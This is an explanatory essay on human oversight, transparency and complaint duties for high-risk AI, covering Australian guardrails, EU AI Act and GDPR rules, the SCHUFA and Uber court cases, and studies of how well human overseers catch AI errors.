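# Human oversight, complaint handling and transparency to users as mandatory AI guardrails

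## The three duties and the people they concern

In AI policy, a guardrail is a requirement on an organisation that develops or uses artificial intelligence. (Software engineers also use the word for a filter that blocks certain outputs of a model.) Governments mostly apply these requirements to high-stakes settings like lending, hiring, policing and welfare, where a wrong output can make somebody lose a job or a home. Three requirements appear repeatedly. An organisation must let competent people oversee its AI system and correct it. It must tell people when and how AI affects them, and give them a way to complain and get a wrong outcome changed.

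The reasoning behind the duties starts from how AI differs from older software. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program and can read them back, whereas an AI system learns patterns from data, so the people who run it often cannot explain a particular result. The system may also process thousands of cases before anyone notices a fault. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), the Australian government's advice to organisations that build or use AI, gives the example of a biased shortlisting tool that rejects hundreds of good job applicants before its owner notices the problem. Testing before launch catches some faults of this kind, and the three duties are meant to address the rest.

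### The Australian proposal

A convenient text to work from is the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a consultation paper from September of that year. In it the department proposed that anyone who develops or deploys high-risk AI should have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect its systems and manage the quality and origin of its data
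4. test models, then monitor the system in use
5. enable human control or intervention, so as to achieve "meaningful human oversight"
6. inform end users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content
7. establish processes through which people can challenge the use of AI or its outcomes
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that let third parties check compliance
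10. carry out conformity assessments, which are formal checks that the organisation complies with the guardrails, before launch and periodically afterwards.

The three duties are guardrails 5, 6 and 7. The paper had no legal force, and the guardrails were still voluntary when the government issued new guidance in October 2025. European Union law has similar rules for all three. The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems and requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and gives people a right to contest them.

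Alongside the proposal, the department published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which organisations could adopt at once. Its first nine guardrails closely match the proposed mandatory ones, but its tenth is continuing engagement with the people a system affects, rather than conformity assessments. The standard covers all organisations, whether or not their AI is high-risk, and its first version focuses more on those that use AI than on those that build it. In October 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and extended the advice to developers. All three duties remain. Human control has its own practice, telling people about AI is part of sharing essential information, and complaints and redress are part of understanding impacts.

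### A lender and the people around it

To illustrate the three duties, suppose a lender uses AI to decide 10,000 loan applications a month and gets 5% of them wrong, meaning that a careful loan officer with all the facts would have decided otherwise. That is 500 wrong decisions a month, or 6,000 a year. Some are refusals of people who qualified, and others are loans to people who did not. On the day of the decision, nobody at the lender knows which decisions are wrong. These round figures are invented and are not estimates of any real lender's error rate.

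The lender bought its system from a software company. That company is the developer, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources defines as whoever designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications (EU law says "provider"). The lender is the deployer, because it uses the system to supply a service. One organisation can hold both roles. If the lender retrains the model on its own past loans, it has adapted a model, which under the department's wording makes it a developer too. The department asked for views on how much a deployer may change a system before it takes on a developer's obligations. Under EU law, a deployer takes on a provider's obligations when it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it.

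The paper uses the single term "end user" for those on the receiving side. Its glossary defines an end user as any person or organisation that uses or deals with an AI-based product or service, or "is impacted by it" once it is in operation. An applicant whom the lender refuses is therefore an end user, even if the exchange was entirely on paper and only a clerk used the software. The broad definition makes sense because Guardrail 6 requires that "end-users" be informed, and under a narrower one the lender could comply by putting a notice on the clerk's screen.

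The drawback is that "end user" now covers people in very different positions. Someone typing questions into the lender's chatbot can read a label in the chat window. A refused applicant may never see a screen, and neither may the applicant's partner, who was going to live in the house. To reach them, the lender has to work out who they are and then send them something. So it helps to keep "end user" for a person who uses or talks to the system directly and to call anyone affected by its output an "affected party", though a person can be both.

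The department drew much the same distinction in the voluntary standard, where *Terms and definitions* defines an "AI user" as an entity that uses or relies on an AI system and an "affected stakeholder" as an entity affected by the system's decisions or behaviour. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's 2025 guidance changed the meaning of "AI user" again, applying it to organisations, roughly as a synonym for "deployer". Anyone comparing the Australian documents therefore has to check each time whether "user" means the organisation deploying the system, its employee or its customer.

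### Which systems count as high-risk

The mandatory guardrails would apply only to high-risk AI, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed to define in two ways. If a system's uses are known or foreseeable, an organisation would consider the risk of harm to a person's human rights, physical or mental health or safety, legal position or reputation, to groups (including the collective rights of cultural groups), and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law. It would also consider how severe and widespread each harm could be. General-purpose AI models, which people can use or adapt for many purposes, would all be covered because nobody can foresee every use. The EU and a draft Canadian law instead list high-risk uses. A list is easier to apply but can include harmless systems in a listed field, and the department was still asking which approach people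 preferred. In the department's examples, software that scans CVs and determines who is suitable for a job is high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records is unlikely to be. The lender would be covered under any of these approaches. The department mentions access to finance when it explains the principle on legal effects, and the EU list includes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness.

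### Guardrail 5: human control or intervention

Guardrail 5 requires organisations to ensure that people can understand a high-risk system, oversee its operation and intervene where necessary. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources saw it partly as a way to address risks that the other guardrails cannot deal with once the system is running. The developer must build the system so that oversight is possible, and the deployer must give its overseers the skills to interpret the output and judge its quality. Overseers must have access to information about the outputs and understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to tell good advice from bad.

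These duties do not require a human in every decision. The department accepted that real-time involvement is sometimes impractical and may even make a system less reliable. In those cases, the developer should design the system so that a person can review its operation and outputs and reverse a decision if necessary. The lender could therefore have a loan officer check each of the 10,000 applications before the answer goes out, or let the system decide alone and have an officer reopen cases afterwards. Checking every application takes far more staff time, but if cases are only reopened later, a person who was wrongly refused may lose the house in the meantime.

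The mandatory text concentrates on what the overseer knows, while the voluntary standard is more explicit about what the overseer may do. *The 10 guardrails*, the department's published list of actions under that standard, tells deployers to give each system an accountable person with suitable competence, tools and resources, and enough authority to intervene. Deployers should also document, before the system goes live, what skills its oversight demands and what intervention involves. Authority seems to me more important than knowledge, because an officer who understands the model but may not overrule it cannot correct its decisions. But these are all requirements for staffing and design. The lender could meet every one of them while its officers missed most of the 500 errors, because nothing in guardrail 5 depends on how many errors the overseers catch.

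### Guardrail 6: informing people

Guardrail 6 contains three requirements. An organisation must tell people when it uses AI to make or inform decisions relevant to them, tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and apply "best efforts" to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable as such. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources chose only a best-efforts standard because labelling and watermarking, which embeds a marker in the output that software can detect, are still developing and have technical drawbacks. The developer must also build in a way to label output wherever that is technically feasible.

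For the lender, the requirement about decisions matters most, and it covers decisions that AI is used to "make or inform". If the model only produces a score and a loan officer signs the refusal, AI has still informed the decision, so the lender must still notify the applicant. If the requirement covered only decisions made by AI, a deployer could avoid it by having a person sign each one. Privacy law is moving in the same direction. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre notes that specific transparency provisions for some automated decisions apply in Australia from 10 December 2026.

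The communication has to be clear, accessible and relevant, but its form is largely up to the organisation. In *The 10 guardrails*, the department asks deployers to decide when, how often and in how much detail to tell people, and how to allow for their knowledge of AI and their accessibility needs. But a notice that AI took part does not give a refused applicant the reason for the decision or the income figure the system relied on. The applicant has to look to guardrail 7 for those.

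### Guardrail 7: challenging use or outcomes

Guardrail 7 requires processes through which people negatively affected by a high-risk system can contest an AI-enabled decision or complain about their experience or treatment. A loan applicant who contests a refusal wants the loan, but one who complains that the chatbot was insulting, or that the lender used irrelevant personal data in the model, may have no decision to overturn. The heading refers to challenging "use" as well as outcomes, so the guardrail could cover the objection that the lender should not be using AI for this purpose.

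The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the processes must include an internal complaint-handling function, assigned responsibility for human oversight and intervention when a complaint arrives, and enough information for affected people about the system's use or outcomes to make a challenge "meaningful and effective". The organisation must put all this in place before the first complaint comes in, and the process must work alongside existing rights under consumer and administrative law.

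Guardrail 7 sets no deadline for answering a complaint and no remedy for one that succeeds. The complaint avenues it requires are internal, so the lender would be judging its own decisions. It also places the duty on deployers alone; the developer's entry for it is blank in the department's breakdown of obligations by role. If an applicant says the model misread a period of parental leave, the lender's complaints officer may need the software company's help to find out whether it did, but the guardrail would not require the company to help. The voluntary standard deals with this by contract. In *The 10 guardrails*, the department advises deployers to agree with their supplier on a process for raising issues and contested outcomes. The 2025 guidance goes further by advising developers themselves to build in ways for people to understand, challenge and appeal AI decisions. The National Artificial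 Intelligence Centre also wants the staff who review feedback to be able to trigger redress, but only where the organisation is obliged to provide it.

### How the duties depend on one another

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources treats the three as connected. It says under guardrail 6 that people need to know they are interacting with AI so that they can seek redress, and under guardrail 7 that the complaint process "closely links to guardrails 5 and 6". In the lender's case, an applicant who does not know that AI was involved has no reason to question what it did. If applicants know about the AI but not what information it used, they can say only that the refusal feels unfair. Even a precise and correct objection will not help if the person who reads it cannot change the result.

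Because each step depends on the one before, losses multiply. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 applicants. Half learn that AI played a part, half of those get information they can use and go on to complain, and half of the complaints reach someone able and willing to reverse the decision. Twelve or thirteen of the 100 then get their loan. These proportions are invented, but whatever the real ones are, complaints can't correct a larger share of errors than the share that gets through the weakest step. If few applicants read the lender's notices, even an excellent complaints office will correct few errors.

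Guardrail 5 applies at two points in this sequence. Human reviewers are needed at the end to decide complaints, but an overseer can also catch a wrong decision before the applicant hears of it. This early check matters more for some errors, such as wrongly approved loans. Applicants rarely object to getting a loan they asked for, at least until they fall behind on the payments, so the lender will usually have to find the mistake itself.

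## What counts as human oversight

Guardrail 5 lets an organisation choose whether a person checks every decision in advance or can reverse decisions afterwards. Both are called human oversight, as is a manager's power to withdraw the system. These roles need different people and fail in different ways, so a loan applicant who is told only that "a human oversees the system" learns very little about what that oversight involves.

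### Approving, monitoring and deciding on use

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. At the lender, the model would recommend a refusal and the letter would wait until a loan officer signed it. A human is *on the loop* when decisions go out by default and the person can stop or change them, for instance if each letter left at six in the evening unless an officer pulled it first. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the approver to a gate and the monitor to a switch. If the officer were off sick, the letters would pile up under the first arrangement but all go out under the second.

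On this definition, a person who must sign off on a decision is in the loop even if they sign without reading. An influential scale of automation from 2000 places a computer that acts once a human approves at level 5, and one that gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these levels, not just slightly in degree as the adjacent numbers suggest, because at level 6 the decision takes effect even if nobody does anything.

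A monitor's power also depends on timing. An officer who can stop a letter before it is sent can still help that applicant, but one who reads the logs every Friday can change only how the system treats later applicants. Baum and Laux classify monitoring by whether the person can act before the decision takes effect, however long the wait, so checking a batch of letters held overnight counts as live monitoring. They also count limits that people set beforehand as a form of on-the-loop control, provided those people can revise the limits once they see how the system behaves. For example, the lender might bar the model from refusing anyone who has banked there for ten years. Such limits matter most for AI agents, which can act too fast for anyone to follow.

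Somebody also has to decide whether the lender uses the model, for which loans, and when to withdraw it. Policy writers often call this person the human *in command*. The role overlaps with setting limits in advance, but it includes the option of not using AI, which checking individual cases does not. A loan officer might correct forty refusals of people returning from parental leave, but only the head of lending can stop using the model for those cases.

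One person can hold several of these roles at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for either role, though the driver may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. Saying that a human is in the loop therefore means little without specifying which decision the human is involved in, and the SCHUFA case below depended on that question.

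Larger organisations divide oversight among different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three layers of oversight and illustrates them with examples from medicine. A radiologist corrects a mistake in one patient's AI-generated report. A system designer monitors the model for drift, a change in its performance over time, and eventually retrains it. A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. The hospital needs the designer and the compliance officer because the radiologist's correction does not change the model.

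Human review after a complaint differs from all of these because the affected party starts it, it concerns one decision that has usually already taken effect, and the reviewer has to say whether that decision was right. An overseer chooses what to look at and may never learn an applicant's name. The officer who reads Friday's logs might find that the model undervalues freelance income and have it fixed, but that wouldn't give a loan to the freelancers it had already refused. If one of them complained, a reviewer might grant the loan without noticing that the model undervalues freelance income in general.

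### The five abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider (the developer) of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article applies to listed uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do.

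The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies and unexpected performance. The lender's officers, for example, might need to know that scores are less reliable for self-employed people because the training data contained few of them. The software company has to tell the lender this, because a general course on AI would not cover it.

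They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows that it is wrong. The Act mentions in particular systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers, which include the lender's system if an officer signs each refusal. This is an odd requirement for software, since awareness of a bias is a state of mind and may not be enough to overcome it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, conclude that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an officer with 150 files to clear before lunch will rely on the score regardless of the instructions in the manual. The requirement is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example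 of a rule that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle, and lists awareness of automation bias as one component of such oversight.

The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. A score of 0.62 might be a probability of repayment, a probability of default or a rank among this month's applicants, and an officer who confuses them will make mistakes with confidence. The Act refers to the available interpretation tools, which could include a display of the factors that moved the score.

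They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or stop it, through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. What is safe depends on the task. For the lender, it presumably means that applications wait for an officer rather than being refused automatically.

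The provider must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Like guardrail 5, the article sets no share of errors that overseers must catch and does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so monitoring will often be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement where it is considered disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, although a false match in these fields can do a lot of harm.

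### The deployer's duty to assign people

The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The article lets the deployer organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has specified. For example, the software company may specify that a trained officer must be able to reverse refusals, but the lender decides how many officers to employ and what other duties they have. One highly competent officer with full authority, handling 10,000 applications a month alone, would satisfy most of the wording. Only the word "support" might be read to require that the officer has enough time.

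Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it presents a risk as the Act defines one, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. This concession does not mention the duty to assign competent people, so the lender would still have to do that.

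*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough to show human oversight. A chart can show who answers to whom, but not whether the person assigned to oversight knows the model or has ever overruled it.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

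The AI Act sets out what overseers must be able to do, whereas Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made without human involvement. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, read this as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even if nobody invokes it. Article 22 also covers more than the AI Act, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data, not only to high-risk AI.

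There are three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In return, it must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. These rights fall under human review after a complaint, since they don't require anyone to be involved before the decision is made.

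Much therefore depends on the word "solely". Under guidelines from European data protection regulators, quoted in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a decision is not solely automated if a human assesses the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision. The slides add that the human's part must not be merely symbolic.

Article 22's safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, which gives deployers an incentive to avoid them by adding a person to the process. If that person's involvement is enough to take the decision outside Article 22, the prohibition no longer applies, and the applicant loses the right under that article to demand human intervention. The applicant is better off if the officer really considers the case, but worse off if the officer merely signs the decision.

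### Can monitoring protect people better than approval?

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires an overseer who has been systematically prepared for the job and can monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. This differs from the human in the loop that many readers take Article 22 to demand. They argue that an approval step guarantees only that somebody acted, so a person who clicks "approve" on everything satisfies it. The approver is also part of the process. At the lender, the queue moves only when she signs, which gives her a reason to keep signing and makes it harder for her to notice that the whole process has gone wrong. Baum and Laux conclude that well-implemented monitoring "may" provide stronger protection than the approval that the wording of Article 22 seems to demand.

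Stated this way, the argument compares good monitoring with bad approval, so monitoring looks better almost by definition. A fairer comparison gives both the same staff time. Suppose the lender can pay for 500 hours of officers' time a month. If officers must approve all 10,000 applications, they have three minutes for each. Alternatively, every letter goes out after two days unless an officer steps in, and software picks the 1,000 most doubtful cases for officers to read, at thirty minutes each. Suppose also that officers catch 20% of the errors in the cases they read when they have three minutes per case, and 80% when they have thirty.

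Compulsory approval then catches 100 of the month's 500 errors. If the doubtful tenth contains 60% of the errors, monitoring catches 240. If the software picks no better than chance, that tenth contains only 50 errors and monitoring catches 40. The two arrangements catch the same number when the selected tenth contains a quarter of all the errors. These percentages are invented, and real ones would have to come from experiments on overseers, which Baum and Laux's conceptual paper does not include. But the example shows that monitoring by selection does better only if somebody can tell in advance roughly where the errors are. When a model is confidently wrong, for instance because it reads parental leave as unemployment, the case may never be flagged as doubtful.

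Baum and Laux also concede that moving people from approval to monitoring may make effective oversight more difficult. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's argument, in her 1983 article on the "ironies of automation", that automation often makes the remaining human work harder while giving people less practice at it. A monitor also has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part.

When the officers are overwhelmed, a gate delays decisions, while a switch lets errors through. Delay is usually less harmful than error when the decision is to deport someone, but it may well be more harmful when the decision is whether to release an emergency payment.

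The legal contrast is less sharp than the wording of the two articles suggests. Article 22 allows a lender that can rely on an exception to decide automatically, as long as it offers human intervention afterwards. Regulators and courts also do not accept every signature as human involvement. A lender that moved from real approval to monitoring would be making most of its decisions solely by automated means, and would then owe applicants the Article 22 safeguards. Applicants are arguably better off with a competent monitor and a right to human intervention than with a hurried signature.

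Baum and Laux are right that a compulsory signature is weak protection, but that is no reason to drop individual approval where errors are hard to spot in advance or hard to undo. The lender could also have officers approve the doubtful cases while someone outside the lending team monitors the totals. Baum and Laux recommend a similar arrangement where the approver is the only plausible overseer, with an independent person at a higher level and a system that shows the approver when her judgement departs from independent benchmarks.

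### What an overseer needs

Whether she approves decisions or monitors them, the loan officer must be able to correct a wrong one. Suppose the model mistakes eight months of parental leave for unemployment and recommends refusing a home loan. To suspect a mistake, the officer needs to understand lending and this model's weaknesses. She also needs information the model lacked or misread, such as a letter from the applicant's employer, and time to read it. She needs the authority to approve the loan herself, because the applicant may lose the house if a manager doesn't consider her recommendation until next month. She must also be able to disagree with the model without being penalized.

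Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for failing another. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. They consider it especially dangerous to make overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, because this creates an illusion of human control. If the officer at the lender lacked that power, the officer's signature would mainly show whom to blame.

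Information is harder to supply than it looks, because the officer's view of the case may itself come from the system. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgement before weighing the machine's output from people whose thinking already depends on the machine. A judge who sees a risk score but also knows the case file and the law belongs to the first group. Their example of the second is an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped her idea of a dangerous patient. She can still override an alert, but she is a less independent check than she appears. This is a reason for the lender to show officers the application before the score.

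Freedom from penalty is the condition employers can most easily overlook, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions it. The penalty can be informal. If the officer approves a loan against the model's recommendation and the borrower defaults, the file shows that she made the decision, but if she follows the model and refuses somebody who would have repaid, nobody finds out. An officer who wants to keep her job will therefore learn to follow the model, however good her training was.

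### SCHUFA: where the decision happens

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders with scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

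The CJEU held in December 2023 that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22, where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court considered the term "decision" broad enough to cover a calculated probability, and SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because, on the Wiesbaden court's findings, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted, OQ would be left without protection, since SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring and the bank generally would not know enough to explain it. SCHUFA's scoring is therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 covers it.

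No human was in the loop when the score was produced, although a bank employee may have been in the loop for the loan decision. The court therefore treated the score as a decision in its own right. An organisation can't rely on a human at the end of a process if an earlier automated step has in effect decided the outcome.

The court looked at outcomes, which are easier to document than anyone's state of mind. It did not examine what the bank's staff knew, how long they had or whether they could depart from the score. But outcomes are ambiguous evidence of how well staff oversee a model. If the lender's model is wrong in 5% of cases, an officer who corrected every error would still agree with it 95% of the time, and a careless officer can have almost the same rate. Near-constant agreement shows that a score is influential, which was enough for the CJEU, but not whether the officer was careful.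 The ruling also depends heavily on the Wiesbaden court's description of the facts. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) considers it less clear that a score is a decision than that the other conditions were met, and notes that the CJEU relied on that description to settle the point. A bank whose staff often lent to people with low scores would have a different case.

### Uber and Ola: who the humans were

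Judges in Amsterdam examined the role of human reviewers after drivers for the ride-hailing apps Uber and Ola went to court over automated decisions about them. Some had lost their Uber accounts after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. The Amsterdam District Court decided two cases on Uber and one on Ola in March 2021 (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). Uber argued that employees had reviewed its algorithms' decisions, and the court accepted that humans were involved. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023. According to barristers at Fountain Court Chambers, it held that on the facts the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

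The court's reasons match two of the conditions above, knowledge and information. TaxiPoint, a trade publication whose account follows the drivers' side, reports that staff at an Uber office in Krakow made the decisions remotely and that the drivers had no chance to be heard. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had, so it had not shown that they met the knowledge condition. The reviewers also lacked information that only the drivers could give. Even with ample time and full authority, a reviewer could not tell from the trip data whether a driver took a detour to pad the fare or to avoid a closed road.

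Uber lost on this point because there was too little evidence that humans had actually intervened. A deployer that wants to rely on its reviewers should therefore record who they are, what they know and what they considered. The stakes were high for these drivers because Uber had described their deactivations as final, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber was slow to comply with the ruling, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

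WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises the dispute with Ola as one over access to data, including a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. Across the linked cases, the Court of Appeal treated fraud scores, ride assignment and price calculation, among other things, as automated decisions. It did so eight months before the CJEU reached a similar conclusion about SCHUFA.

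In August 2026 the French data protection authority (CNIL) announced in *Automated decisions* (2026) that its Dutch counterpart had fined Uber €824,990,000. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The incidents occurred between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed and there is no final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber also disputes the facts, saying in a news report carried by Euronext, *Dutch regulator fines Uber*, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a human reviewed those accounts before any permanent deactivation, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

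Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, its temporary ones remain a problem. A suspended driver earns nothing through the app, and the Dutch authority counts that as a significant effect in itself. On that view, a careful human review later does not make up for an automatic suspension. The same reasoning could apply to the lender if it refused applicants automatically and had officers reopen cases later. The lender would then need one of the exceptions.

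Drivers are also contesting decisions that no employee could realistically review one at a time without keeping passengers waiting too long. In a collective claim against Uber, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay for each ride and automatically allocating rides. If the claim succeeds, Uber will probably have to bring these systems under one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards it requires, or change how it pays drivers and assigns their work.

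## How often human overseers catch errors

An overseer who may overrule an AI system can correct its wrong decisions, but can also spoil its right ones. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong decisions that overseers correct, and *f* the share of right decisions that they spoil. The errors left after oversight are the ones the overseers missed plus the ones they introduced:

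error rate after oversight = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without oversight the error rate is e, so oversight reduces errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f.

At the lender, e is 5%, so 500 of the month's 10,000 decisions are wrong. Suppose officers check every application, correct 40% of the wrong decisions and wrongly change 2% of the right ones. They correct 200 errors but introduce 190 new ones among the 9,500 right decisions, which leaves 490 errors. If they wrongly changed 2.2% of the right decisions, the lender would end up with 509 errors, more than if the officers had checked nothing.

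Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one here, so d must be more than 19 times f for the officers to reduce the total number of errors. The required ratio rises as the model improves. If the software company cut the error rate to 2% and the officers carried on as before, they would correct 80 errors and add 196, turning 200 errors into 316. If a faulty update instead made the model wrong half the time, the same officers would correct 2,000 errors and add only 100. Mediocre overseers therefore help most when the system breaks down, which is a good part of the reason for having them.

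For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is met when more than half of the overrides are right. The lender's officers overrule the model 390 times and are right 200 times, which barely meets it. The formula also weights all errors equally. A lender that thinks a wrongful refusal is much worse than a bad loan might reasonably accept more total errors to have fewer wrongful refusals.

### Doctors given wrong advice

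Researchers rarely report d and f. Most of them test whether people do better with AI than without it, but oversight requirements are based on the assumption that AI does better with a person checking it. Occasionally, the published counts are enough to test both.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions, first alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's and abandoned 23 right ones.

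The physicians made 128 errors, compared with the 92 they would have made by accepting everything CORA suggested. The counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those, so d is about 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians finished with a wrong answer in 67 of those, so f is about 10%. These were exam questions rather than patients, and nobody had asked the physicians to act as overseers, but the result shows that a person can benefit from a system and still make its output worse.

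Most of the 67 spoiled answers came from physicians who started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's correct one. This complicates the advice to show loan officers the application before the score, because an officer may then stick to her first impression even when the score is correct.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 8 of the 23 decisions (35%) where they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of the 25 (92%) where they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the misleading ones may have clustered on harder questions. Still, such a large gap suggests that a system is hardest to overrule when it shows plausible evidence for its mistakes.

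Wrong AI advice also misleads doctors who have been trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the rate of correct first diagnoses was nearly 30 percentage points lower in the cases with planted errors.

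Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The trial was small, and half of the advice in the flawed group was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a working system. This high error rate may have biased the result, but the direction is unclear. A physician who spots one planted error has good reason to distrust the rest of the advice, so physicians might catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

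Explaining an AI's advice does not reliably help overseers catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, summarizes earlier trials. In one, by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians became less accurate when they received systematically biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another, by Everett and colleagues (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but the teams of doctor and AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

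People also miss errors when they check the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three user studies, which found that participants missed small errors with large consequences when they read an agent's record of its steps. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. An employer therefore learns little about how well overseers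 catch errors by asking whether they feel in control.

### Recruiters and lenders

In medicine, overseers can usually compare a decision with a right answer. Discrimination is harder to catch because each decision may look reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only across many of them.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people in the United States shortlisted candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three. Four candidates were equally qualified, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and served to catch people who weren't paying attention. Participants first chose without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations, some balanced and some biased towards one group.

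Without AI, participants picked a mostly white shortlist for the high-status jobs 49% of the time. This share rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group. With a milder bias modelled on real systems, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Even people who called the recommendations poor were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for these jobs when the AI recommended only candidates from the other group.

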